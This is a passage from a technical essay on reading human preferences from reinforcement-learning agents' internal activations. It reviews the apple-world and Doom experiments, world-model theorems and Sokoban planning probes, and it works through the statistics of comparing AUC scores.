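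A final experiment used "blind" agents that could see only their own square and what they were holding. The partner's competence varied with how often it acted at random. Blind recurrent agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for a network without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that partner models emerge even in blind agents. But soup counts are less direct evidence than a probe, since an agent could respond to an empty pot without estimating why it is empty.

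The probing results call for some caution. For each kitchen, the experimenters trained agents from five random starting points and kept the one with the highest reward, so the comparison rests on few trained networks. They trained the probes on 16 of the 20 starts for each partner and tested them on the other four, so every partner in the test data had also appeared in the training data. They also didn't train a probe on the raw history of observations, so of the four claims above, the study supports decodability but not the claim that the memory needs fewer labels than the observations. Finally, a waiting time is a simple fact about what a partner can do, and the study doesn't show whether agents would represent what a partner wants just as readily.

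### What a competent agent must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve enough different goals must contain a world model, however it was built or trained. A world model, in their sense, gives the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the transition probabilities don't change over time. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state, chooses its actions deterministically, and accepts goals as input, including sequences of subgoals and goals of the form "achieve either this or that". The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

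The agent needn't be perfect. The assumption is that for every goal up to depth *n*, it satisfies a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(\text{best agent succeeds})$$

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

We can then extract the model by giving the agent carefully chosen goals and watching its first action. Suppose we want the probability that the person gets angry when the robot reaches for a tenth apple, and the true value is 30%. The robot must press a green or red button and then reach for a tenth apple on 20 separate occasions. If it pressed green, it succeeds if she gets angry at most *k* times, and if it pressed red, it succeeds if she gets angry more than *k* times. A robot that maximises its chance of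 success presses the button for the more likely outcome.

We repeat the question for each value of *k*. With *k* = 5, the chance of "at most five" is 42%, so the robot presses red. With *k* = 6, the chance of "at most six" is 61%, so it presses green. The robot switches at six out of 20, so we estimate 30% without looking inside the network or asking the robot for a probability.

More occasions give a finer estimate but require deeper goals. If *P* is the true probability and $\hat{P}$ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

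$$|\hat{P}-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For *P* = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.15 at depth 21 and at most 0.05 at depth 201. Deep enough goals make the error small at any failure rate below 100%, but rarer events require greater depth. At depth 201, the bound for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.003, which exceeds the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needn't contain a model at all. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from its choices, even if it is optimal.

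They also tried a version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state. The failure rate δ must now be below one half, because an agent that chooses between the two buttons by coin toss always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing. The error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

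This extension is relevant to preferences because a person's mood is usually hidden. But Cifuentes points out that the result is odd, because the goals refer to the true state and the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world. Once it has pressed a button, moving at random is a good enough strategy, since there is no penalty for taking longer. Adding one might make the theorem false.

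The theorems imply that if the reactions of a person in the orchard are part of the robot's environment, and the robot can achieve a wide range of long goals there, then its choices encode how likely she is to react in each way. This supports the instrumental argument but leaves large gaps. Wichers's agent had one goal, to collect reward, and the theorems don't cover agents with a single goal. They also apply to the agent's choices, not its activations, so they don't show where in the network the model is or whether a simple probe could read it. And they don't establish that the agent uses the model to plan.

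The model also covers only what happens, not why. The generous person who loses her temper at ten apples and the person who really wants them back react the same way, so the same model describes both. A preference with no effect on what she does, such as her silent dislike of the motors, doesn't change any of these probabilities. If we made her annoyance part of the state and the robot could see it, there would be nothing hidden to recover. If the robot couldn't see it, Cifuentes's result would require a robot that is already good at goals defined by her annoyance.

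### What the scene already reveals

Even if the agent learns the preference, looking inside it may be unnecessary. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually been living in a place before a robot arrives and have arranged it to suit themselves, so its current state is evidence of what they want.

In one test environment, a person called Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The robot has never seen her move, but it sees that the vase is intact even though she has been walking around the room. If she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

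Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that she cares and that she doesn't, and that a careless person breaks the vase on half of her walks across the room. After one walk, an intact vase raises the probability that she cares from 50% to 67%. After five walks, it is 97%. The algorithm that Shah and colleagues developed does something similar for a whole reward function with weights θ. It calculates how likely the current state $s_0$ would be if Alice had been pursuing that reward, by adding up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led there:

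$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

The method assumes that Alice usually picks the better action when it is much better than the alternatives and chooses almost at random when the difference is small. It then adjusts the weights to make the current state more likely. In the vase room, this gave broken vases a negative weight, and the robot walked around the vase. In another environment, the robot had no instructions, but it inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked, and started picking them.

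The method fails for preferences about things that Alice's behaviour never affected. When Shah and colleagues moved the vase far from any route she would have taken, the fact that it was intact was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it on the way to the door. They also give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but did not put there. These are largely the same preferences that an agent would have no reason to learn from Alice's reactions, so combining the two sources may not recover them.

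The observation baseline may therefore be stronger in a real home, where the scene holds traces of people's past choices, than in a simulation that places objects at random. But inferring preferences from those traces requires knowing how the world works. Shah and colleagues gave their algorithm the exact rules of each environment and a hand-written list of features. A predictor trained on 50 labelled images has neither, but an agent with long experience of the environment may have learned something like the rules. If activations need fewer labels, this may be one reason.

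### Neither too easy nor too hard

A reader of the 2021 follow-up suggested in the comments that only some preferences are worth testing. Some are so easy that a predictor can learn them directly from the observations, and the reader thought "too many apples" might be one. Others, such as judging how sublime a haiku is, are so hard that the agent won't have learned them either. There may be preferences in between that the agent has learned but that a predictor struggles to learn from the observations, and the agent's activations could have a clear advantage only for those.

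The reader asked how the team had found environments in this middle range. Team member Mislav Jurić replied that they had mostly relied on intuition, then adjusted based on results. They had tried many set-ups in Doom. They had also prepared an environment based on the strategy game StarCraft II, but training there was unstable and expensive, and they dropped it after the negative results in Doom. Another team member had proposed studying which environments lead agents to learn human preferences, but the team ended the project without doing so.

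Activations beat observations in the apple world, although Jurić agreed that this environment was probably too easy. Counting apples is a simple rule to state, but a network that starts from pixels and has 50 labels may still not learn it. Difficulty therefore depends on the number of labels and the type of predictor. An experimenter can measure it by training the observation baseline on 50, 500 and 5,000 labels, since a simulation can generate as many as needed. If 50 are enough, the agent's activations can't add anything useful. If the baseline is still near chance with 5,000, the observations may not contain the preference in any usable form.

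If the experimenter keeps changing the environment until activations beat observations, the final comparison will partly reflect how many environments she tried. She can avoid this by choosing the environment using only the observation baseline and the agent's reward, and not examining the activations until the choice is final.

### A checklist for designing the environment

1. Calculate what the preference is worth to the agent. Compare the reward of the best strategy that knows it with the best strategy that ignores it, and change the costs if the gap is small.

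2. Give the agent a decision whose best answer depends on the preference, and several steps of consequences after each decision. Check that it can't do as well by avoiding the person or outpacing her.

3. Separate the preference from its trigger. Let people differ in how many apples they tolerate, and let more than one thing upset them, so that an apple count no longer matches the label.

4. Use a varied population and keep some people out of training altogether, both for the agent and for the probe. Shuffle roles and positions between episodes.

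5. If the preference only shows over time, give the agent a memory and give the observation baseline the same history.

6. Swap the person partway through some test episodes. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change when the new person wants something different, it probably isn't tracking the preference, and probing it is premature.

7. Train a control agent in the same environment with the link between the preference and its reward removed.

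8. Measure how many labels the observation baseline needs, and fix the environment before probing any activations.

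## Extracting a preference predictor from the agent

Once an agent has trained in a suitable environment, an engineer can try to read the preference from its network. Wichers's experiment is a useful template for the order of the steps.

1. **Freeze the agent.** Further training would change what each activation stands for, so the weights have to stay fixed from here on. Wichers trained several deep Q-networks, agents that estimate the total future reward of each available action and take the action with the highest estimate. He kept the one that earned the most reward.

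2. **Run it, record activations and label them.** He drew a random sample of moments and paired the activations at each one with a label for whether the simulated human was satisfied.

3. **Choose where to read.** He used the last hidden layer, just before the network's outputs.

4. **Choose a reader.** This is the model that turns activations into a preference score. He tried several.

5. **Fit the reader and select its settings.** For each reader, he tried random combinations of settings, training on 50 labelled moments and scoring on 100 others. He ran each combination four times with different splits of the data, and stopped training early to prevent overfitting. He then retrained with the best settings ten times, using 50 moments for training and 500 for validation, and repeated this on his four best agents.

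The figure of 50 labels therefore leaves out those used to choose the settings. A real person would have to supply at least 150. The image-based predictors were allowed the same extra labels, so leaving them out of the count doesn't favour the activations.

### Fitting a linear probe

Logistic regression is the usual way to fit a linear probe. If $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$ is the probe's score for moment *i*, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the label $y_i$ is 1 for satisfied and 0 for unsatisfied, it chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

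$$-\sum_i \left[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Suppose the network has two units with activations of 2 and 1, and the probe has weights of 1 and −0.5 and a constant of −0.5. The weighted sum plus the constant is 1, so the probe predicts a 73% chance that the person is satisfied. If she is, the label exceeds the prediction by 0.27. The next training step changes each weight in proportion to that error times its unit's activation, so the first weight changes twice as much as the second.

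The last term in the formula penalises large weights. It matters because a layer may have many more units than there are labels. With 512 units, a linear probe can almost always fit 50 labels perfectly, even if the labels are random.

If the person compares clips instead of marking moments, the engineer can use the Bradley–Terry model from Christiano and colleagues. When the score at each step is $w \cdot h + b$ and both clips have the same length, the model reduces to

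$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\!\left(w \cdot \left(\sum h_1 - \sum h_2\right)\right)$$

This is logistic regression again, with the difference between the two clips' summed activations as the input. The constant *b* cancels out, so comparisons show which of two clips is better but not whether either is good enough. Yes-or-no labels work for a person who is either angry or not, but when satisfaction comes in degrees, comparisons are more suitable.

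### Simpler and stronger readers

The simplest predictor is a single unit. The engineer calculates the AUC of every unit on the labelled moments and keeps the best one. There are no weights to fit, and the method works if one unit happens to encode the preference, but with many units to choose from, the best one may score well by chance. With 25 satisfied and 25 unsatisfied moments, the best of 512 units of independent noise would typically reach an AUC of about 0.75. The engineer therefore has to check the chosen unit's AUC on new labels.

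A small neural network suits preferences that depend on combinations of units, such as the preference for exactly one of the two gates to be open, and it was the best of Wichers's readers. The 2021 follow-up project used a similar method, which the team called agent fine-tuning. They took part of the agent's network, added new layers on top and trained the result on preference labels. Their write-up describes the agent's hidden states as the inputs, which suggests that the agent's layers stayed fixed. If training changes those layers too, the agent becomes a starting point for a new network, and success no longer shows that the original activations held the preference in readable form.

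Some methods try to make up for the shortage of labels by also using unlabelled moments. Wichers used about 20,000. A clustering algorithm sorts the moments into groups with similar activations, and each group takes the majority label of its few labelled members. With ten groups and 50 labels, each group of about 2,000 moments gets its label from about five labelled ones. The method can predict only categories, not degrees of satisfaction, and Wichers dropped it after unpromising early results.

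Dimensionality reduction instead compresses hundreds of activations into a few numbers, so the preference predictor has fewer weights to fit. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) represents each set of activations as a sum of recurring patterns that never cancel each other, which suits layers whose activations are never negative. Neither method needs labels, but this means they can discard information about preferences. If most of the variation in the robot's activations reflects where it is standing, a summary that keeps most of the variation may still lose information about the person's mood. Reduction didn't help in Wichers's experiment.

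The follow-up team also searched the agent's network for a subnetwork that predicts preferences, adapting a method by Ramanujan and colleagues. The method gives each weight a score, runs the network with only the highest-scoring weights switched on, compares the output with the preference labels and adjusts the scores. The weights keep their original values. In the apple world, the reported subnetwork kept 75% of the agent's network.

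Ramanujan and colleagues designed this method for networks with random, untrained weights, where learning consists entirely of choosing which weights to keep. There are more than $10^{299}$ ways to keep half of 1,000 weights, so a search can assemble a computation that the agent never performed. A stronger reader can recover more, but its success is weaker evidence of what the agent had already learned. This trade-off applies to every reader, and this method is an extreme case. A researcher who wants to know what the agent learned should therefore start with single units and linear probes, and note how strong a reader is needed to recover the preference.

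### Where in the network to read

Layers near the input still hold much of the image, while layers near the output hold mostly what matters for the next action. A preference could be hard to read from early layers because the network hasn't computed it yet, and from late layers because the network has already turned it into a choice. In the landmark game studied by Matiisen and colleagues, a probe's performance depended on the layer. The usual approach is to fit a probe at each layer and compare the probes on held-out labels.

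The layer where a probe works best may not be the layer the agent depends on most. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) compared the layer where a variable was most readable with the layer where deleting it did the most damage, and the two differed in every pretrained model he studied.

Another option is to read preferences from the network's outputs. A deep Q-network has one output per action, so there are few numbers to interpret, but each combines everything that affects future reward. Episodes in Wichers's environment ended after a random number of steps, and the agent could see how many remained. A low value might therefore mean that the human was about to get angry or just that time was running out. The outputs were a poorer source than the last hidden layer, as we would expect, because the network computes them from that layer.

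If the preference only shows over time, the agent's memory is the place to look for it. An agent that plans ahead may also have a record of its plans, which would be even more convenient to use.

### Reading a plan

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared these sources for predicting the agent's own behaviour, not a human preference. The agents played Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable.

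| Agent | How it chooses actions | What the predictor received |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | a fixed search procedure explores a learned model of the game | the sequence of simulated moves that the search visited most |
| Thinker | the agent learns how to search a learned model | all its simulated sequences and a summary of the search |
| DRC | a recurrent network runs several rounds of computation per step, without a model of the game | its hidden states from every round |
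| IMPALA | an image-processing network, without a model or memory | its last image-processing layer |

Each agent trained on 25 million steps of play. Chung and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. With 50,000 steps of training data, a predictor given MuZero's current state and action was right 40% of the time. Adding MuZero's plan to the input raised this to 87%. Adding Thinker's plans brought a similar gain, while adding the activations of DRC and IMPALA brought only a moderate one.

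This is partly a matter of format. MuZero's plan is already a list of intended moves, and the predictor mainly has to learn when the agent will stick to it. (MuZero searches again at every step, so it can change course.)

A second task is more relevant to preferences. Chung and colleagues painted one random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The colour didn't affect the reward. The plans of MuZero and Thinker helped here too, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't, probably because those agents didn't need to track the square. Adding earlier layers of IMPALA to the predictor's input improved it slightly, perhaps because those layers still represented the square. Like the square's colour, the orchard owner's unspoken dislike of the robot's motors doesn't affect the agent's reward.

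The planning agents kept information about the blue square because Chung and colleagues had trained the agents' models of the game to reproduce the whole image, not just the parts that affect reward. An orchard robot with such a model might simulate images of the person taking apples back, and a preference predictor could work from those images. The images would still show only her behaviour, and the model would have to be good enough to predict it. Chung and colleagues also ran DRC and IMPALA inside learned models of the game and gave the predictor the simulated moves. With accurate models, this worked better than giving it the planning agents' plans. With deliberately poor models, accuracy in predicting the agent's actions generally fell less with plans than with simulations, but results for the blue square were mixed.

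### What the activations of a Sokoban agent contain

Chung and colleagues left open why DRC's activations helped. The activations might contain plans, or they might just be easier to learn from than the raw state. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence of plans.

They chose two properties of each square on the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The rest of the episode shows which value is correct, so no one had to label the data by hand. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes. DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square, so a linear probe for one square needs 160 weights, 32 for each possible value.

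These probes did far better than linear probes on the observation. Bush and colleagues then gave each probe the surrounding three-by-three patch as well. This improved the probes on the observation a lot, because a probe can compute part of the answer from neighbouring squares. It hardly improved the probes on the memory, which suggests that the agent had already gathered the relevant information at each square. Results varied little across the agent's three layers.

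Bush and colleagues also used the probe's fitted weights to steer the agent. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the weights for "never" to the agent's memory at squares on the short route and the weights for a suitable direction at the start of the long one. The agent walked the long way in 90–99% of attempts, depending on the layer, and pushed a box the long way in 56–81%. With random weights of similar size, the ranges were 28–34% and 4–32%. This is good evidence that the agent uses the information the probe decodes.

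Other work on Sokoban agents supports this. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), linear probes for planned box movements scored 84% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed moves and false alarms, for a network with three layers and three rounds of computation per step. They scored 60% for a network with one layer and one round. A probe for whether the agent was pacing in circles scored only 31%, so not everything about an agent's behaviour can be read this way. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plans to particular channels of the agent's memory. High activation in one of these channels at a given square means that a box there will be pushed in that channel's direction, so an engineer who knows the channel hardly needs a probe to read the plan.

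### Reward information in a few units

The agent might also encode a person's preference in only a few units. The nearest large-scale evidence comes from language models and concerns the model's own chance of success, not a person's preference. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network on a model's hidden states to predict whether the model's answer to a problem would be correct. They used temporal difference learning, which moves each prediction towards the next one and the last prediction towards the actual result, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

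They then ranked the model's units by the total size of the weights connecting each to the probe, and removed the lowest-ranked units from the probe's input. The AUC stayed about the same even with less than 1% of the units left. They call the remaining units value neurons. Before the model began its answer, the probe's AUC was modest, averaging 0.67 across four models and two sets of problems at the best level of pruning. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted better than the probe on both sets.

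Xu and colleagues also looked for units that respond when the chance of success changes. They split each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish it several times from each break to estimate its chance of success at that point. If the estimate rises from 30% to 80% over a paragraph, the prediction error is about 0.5. A second probe learned to predict errors larger than 0.3 in size, and again a small share of the units was enough. These units are called dopamine neurons, after brain cells that signal unexpected rewards. One unit's activation peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported related signals using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to describe activations as combinations of a few features.

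To test whether value neurons matter for behaviour, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% in one layer to zero while a model with 7 billion weights solved maths problems. This cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.0% when done in layer 2, and to 1.2% in layer 5. Zeroing the same number of random units left accuracy at 77.0% in layer 2 and 74.4% in layer 5. Zeroing the units that mattered most to a next-word probe, chosen in the same way, also did no harm. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 had little effect on factual recall, however.

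Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because the selected units may overlap with units that have unusually large activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also points out that zero isn't a neutral setting for a unit, so some of the damage may come from pushing the network into a state it never normally enters. After Jiang deleted the direction that a probe had found, a new probe recovered the same information from what remained, so the size of the performance drop didn't show whether the model needed that information. The corresponding check for value neurons is to fit a new probe to the other 99% of units.

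Even if the value neurons pass every test, they track whether the model will get the answer right, not whether anyone is pleased with it. Their counterpart in the orchard would be a unit that tracks how many apples the robot can expect to keep. That number falls when the person is about to lose her temper, but it also falls at dusk, when she may be content and little time is left for picking. If all 50 labels come from the middle of the day, a probe could rely on this unit and appear to detect her satisfaction. The engineer should therefore label some moments when the robot can expect to keep few apples but the person is happy, and some when it can expect to keep many but she is unhappy.

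## Comparing the agent's activations with its observations

Predicting the person's satisfaction from the robot's activations saves work only if a predictor trained on the robot's observations with the same labels is less accurate. To check this, the engineer trains both predictors and compares them on moments left out of training. Wichers made this comparison in 2020 and found a large difference. A follow-up project he took part in found a small difference in one environment and none in another.

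### The apple world

Wichers built a small grid world that the agent sees as an image. The upper part of the image shows the simulated human and the apples the agent has collected, and the lower part shows the agent and the buttons. The agent can move left, move right or click the button it is standing on. One button collects apples, which earns reward, and another turns on an electric fence. The fence reduces the agent's reward at every step while it is on, so the agent does best by turning it on just before the human gets angry and starts taking apples.

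The image is hard to interpret. Horizontal stripes stand for the human and vertical stripes for the apples, against a checkerboard background, and the colours and the positions of the buttons and apples vary at random. A predictor trained on 50 labels therefore can't do well by learning to associate a bad outcome with, for example, a red patch in one corner.

Wichers took the activations from the last hidden layer of his best agents. He trained each predictor on 50 labelled moments and measured its AUC on 500 others. His main predictor for activations was a small neural network. For the images he used a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture.

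| Input | Network | Best single number | Reduction, then network | Reduction, then best single number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's activations | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Image | 0.80 | – | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Agent's Q-values | 0.79 | 0.63 | – | – |
| Activations of an unpenalized agent | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Image, from the unpenalized agent's world | 0.78 | – | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Autoencoder's code | 0.60 | – | – | – |

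The figures are averages over ten runs, and those for activations are also averages over four agents. A dash marks a combination that Wichers didn't test or that made no sense.

Given a random satisfied moment and a random unsatisfied one, the predictor that reads activations puts them in the wrong order about 7% of the time, compared with 20% for the predictor that reads images. The other rows help explain this gap.

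### What the other rows rule out

Wichers's control agent lost nothing when the human took apples, so it had no need to track the human's mood. A predictor trained on its activations did about as well (0.79) as one trained on images from the same world (0.78). The control agent would still have learned to detect stripes and buttons, which could help a predictor with few labels, but these general-purpose detectors seem to contribute little. The advantage appears only when the human's reactions affect the agent's reward.

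This control depends on the two datasets being equally hard. The agents behave differently, so the unsatisfied moments might have been easier to spot in one dataset than in the other. The image-based predictor scored about the same on both (0.80 and 0.78), which Wichers takes as evidence that they were equally hard.

But the penalty gave the agent several things to learn at once. It had to decide when to turn on the fence, and counting the apples it had taken would help. The unpenalized agent had no reason to count apples or use the fence. The comparison shows that the penalty made the last layer encode something about the human's reactions, which could be a count of apples near the human's limit.

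Another possibility is that the predictor simply reads how much reward the agent expects, since that falls when the human is about to take apples. The agent's Q-values are estimates of exactly this, one for each of its three actions. A predictor trained on them got 0.79, and the best single Q-value got 0.63. So expected reward accounts for part of the result but not all of it. (It is also striking that three numbers did as well as the whole image. With 50 labels, a network evidently can't learn much from these images.)

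The label may explain some of the weakness of the Q-values, because Wichers labels the human as unsatisfied in two situations that could change expected reward in opposite directions. The agent is about to lose apples when the human is angry, but its apples may be safe for a while when the fence has just scared the human away. The paper doesn't report separate AUCs for the two situations, which would show whether the activations track the human's dissatisfaction or only the threat to the agent's apples.

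A single activation reached a surprisingly high AUC of 0.88, above that of the network trained on whole images. Wichers concludes that one neuron holds most of the information about the human's preference. Luck in picking the best of many units can't easily explain this score, because he measured it on 500 other moments.

The columns for dimensionality reduction support the same conclusion. Reduction keeps whatever varies most in the data. Predictors given the reduced images performed at or near chance, presumably because the random colours and positions vary most in the images. Reducing the activations barely affected performance, so the information the predictor used must be one of the main things that vary in the agent's last layer.

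Finally, Wichers tested whether compressed images could replace the agent's activations. He used autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and then reconstruct the image from it. A person could count the apples in the reconstructions, so the code contained the number of apples. But that information was hard to use with few labels. A predictor trained on the code reached only 0.60, even with the best of four autoencoders.

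The table has no row for an untrained network with the agent's layout but random weights. The unpenalized agent partly fills this gap by showing that the layout alone doesn't guarantee a high AUC. However, training can also remove information. An agent with no use for the human may learn to ignore the human, while random weights would preserve some of that information. If an untrained network scored 0.85, we would conclude that ordinary training had removed information about the human and that the penalty had mostly preserved it.

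Wichers also doesn't report the spread between runs or between agents, so the table doesn't show how often a single run would have reversed the ranking.

### The follow-up and its stronger baseline

Wichers continued the work with Riccardo Volpato, Mislav Jurić and Arun Raja at AI Safety Camp 2020, a programme in which small teams try out research projects. They published *Extraction of human preferences* on 24 August 2021. They again used 50 labelled moments for training and 500 for validation, and averaged the results over ten runs.

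| Predictor | Apple world | Doom |
|---|---|---|
| New layers on top of the agent's layers | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Convolutional network on observations | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Reduced activations | 0.82 | – |
| Subnetwork of the agent | 0.73 | 0.75 |

In the apple world, the agent's advantage fell from 0.13 in Wichers's paper to 0.02, mostly because the observation baseline rose from 0.80 to 0.89. The predictor that used the agent scored 0.02 lower than in that paper.

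We don't know why it rose, but the environment may have changed. In the paper, the agent turns on the fence to keep the human away from its apples. In the follow-up's description, the human gets angry and turns on the fence, which costs the agent reward, and the agent has to learn to stop collecting in time. The team also says this is the environment from the paper, so the description may just be imprecise. If the rules did change, the two baselines measure different tasks and we can't compare them.

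If the rules stayed the same, the team must have trained a better image predictor. A convolutional network has many settings, and with only 50 labels, a poor choice can easily lower the AUC by several hundredths. In that case, most of the agent's apparent advantage in 2020 came from a weak baseline. This problem is common to any test of a new method against an old one, because researchers naturally put more effort into the new one. It is worse in the apple world, where the images are hard to learn from and good settings matter more.

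The other two predictors in the apple world did worse than the baseline. The drop for reduced activations is odd because reduction lowered performance by only 0.01 in the 2020 paper. The team doesn't explain the drop.

The more ambitious test used Doom, where the agent could move left or right and fire its weapon. The predictor had to tell whether the monster representing the human was attacking the agent or the infected marine. The agent's layers gave no advantage over its observations, even after 60 rounds of tuning.

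The tie is hard to interpret. The image may plainly show whom the monster is attacking, for instance by the direction it faces, or the agent may have had little reason to track this. The unpenalized agent helped to separate these possibilities in the apple world, but the team reports no such control for Doom. I also find the tie surprising because the agent's layers had processed far more of Doom than 50 images, which should have made it easier to recognise monsters and marines from their activations even if the agent had learned nothing about who was attacking whom.

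### How much of the difference is noise?

An AUC from 500 moments is an estimate, and another 500 would give a slightly different number. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed how to calculate the size of this variation. They applied their method to radiologists telling healthy patients from sick ones, and the same mathematics applies to telling satisfied moments from unsatisfied ones.

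Suppose half of the 500 test moments are satisfied and half are not. (Neither project reports the split.) The AUC is then the share of correctly ordered pairs among 250 × 250 = 62,500 pairs. If these pairs were independent, an AUC of 0.9 would have a standard error of only 0.001. But each moment appears in 250 pairs, so one satisfied moment with an unusually low score spoils many of them at once. Hanley and McNeil's formula takes this into account. With *A* for the AUC, $n_s$ for the number of satisfied moments and $n_u$ for the number of unsatisfied ones,

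$$SE^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_s-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_u-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_s\,n_u}$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random satisfied moments both score above a random unsatisfied one. $Q_2$ is the chance that one random satisfied moment scores above two random unsatisfied ones. We can calculate both from the test scores if we have them. If we only have the AUC, Hanley and McNeil suggest the approximations

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

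These come from assuming a particular shape for the distributions of scores. Hanley and McNeil found that the shape makes little difference and that assuming this one slightly overstates the error when the AUC is 0.8 or more.

For *A* = 0.9, $Q_1$ is 0.818, $Q_2$ is 0.853 and $A^2$ is 0.81. The numerator is 0.09 + 249 × 0.0082 + 249 × 0.0426, or about 12.7. Dividing by 62,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.014.

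To compare two AUCs, we take the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. This is the standard error of the difference if the two predictors were tested on separate moments.

| Comparison | AUCs | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wichers: activations and image | 0.93, 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.023 | 5.6 |
| Wichers: penalized and unpenalized agent | 0.93, 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.023 | 6.0 |
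| Wichers: single unit and image | 0.88, 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.025 | 3.2 |
| Follow-up: agent's layers and observations, apple world | 0.91, 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 1.0 |
| Follow-up: agent's layers and observations, Doom | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.027 | 0.0 |
| Observation baselines: follow-up and Wichers | 0.89, 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.025 | 3.6 |

If two predictors were equally good, their scores would still differ by one standard error or more in about a third of comparisons. A single run with 0.91 against 0.89 would therefore be very weak evidence that the agent's layers help. Wichers's differences are much too large to be this kind of noise. The rise in the baseline is also too large, so something about the environment or the training changed between the two projects.

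The tie in Doom is also less precise than it looks. Two standard errors is about 0.05 in either direction, so the agent's layers could have a true advantage of that size that didn't appear in a single run, though an advantage of 0.13 is very unlikely. Hanley and McNeil warn against taking a small study's failure to find a difference as proof that there is none.

These calculations are rough. If only 50 of the 500 moments were unsatisfied, the standard error of an AUC of 0.9 would be 0.016 or 0.030, depending on which class we treat as positive in the formula. If both predictors were tested on the same moments, a few confusing ones would tend to lower both scores. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) explains that this correlation makes the difference between the scores more precise than it would be if they were independent. With a correlation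 of 0.5, the 0.02 difference in the apple world would be 1.4 standard errors instead of 1.0.

The published figures are also averages over ten runs, which reduces the noise. If every run used completely new test moments, the standard error of the difference would shrink to 0.006, and 0.02 would be about three standard errors. But the choice of the 50 training labels adds noise that the formula doesn't cover. One set might include several moments when the human is just about to lose patience, and another might include none. Suppose this alone moves each predictor's AUC by about 0.03 from run to run. Averaged over ten runs, the standard error of the difference is then about 0.015, and 0.02 is only 1.3 standard errors. I made up the 0.03. The true figure would be easy to calculate from the spread across the ten runs, but neither project published it.

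Agents also differ from one another, and more runs with the same agent can't average that out. Wichers used four agents for his activation results, but doesn't report how much the results varied between them.

An engineer can calculate in advance how many test moments she needs. By Hanley and McNeil's method, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 0.89 and 0.91 requires about 1,670 satisfied and 1,670 unsatisfied moments for each predictor, if she tests the predictors on separate moments and uses a one-sided 5% test. For 0.80 against 0.93, about 65 of each are enough. Extra test moments are easy to generate in a simulation, so there is no reason to stop at 500.

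### Fewer labels or a simpler reader

Wichers's comparison is about the number of labels. An agent can also help by rearranging the information so that a simpler reader is enough. The evidence for this is stronger, although it doesn't come from human preferences.

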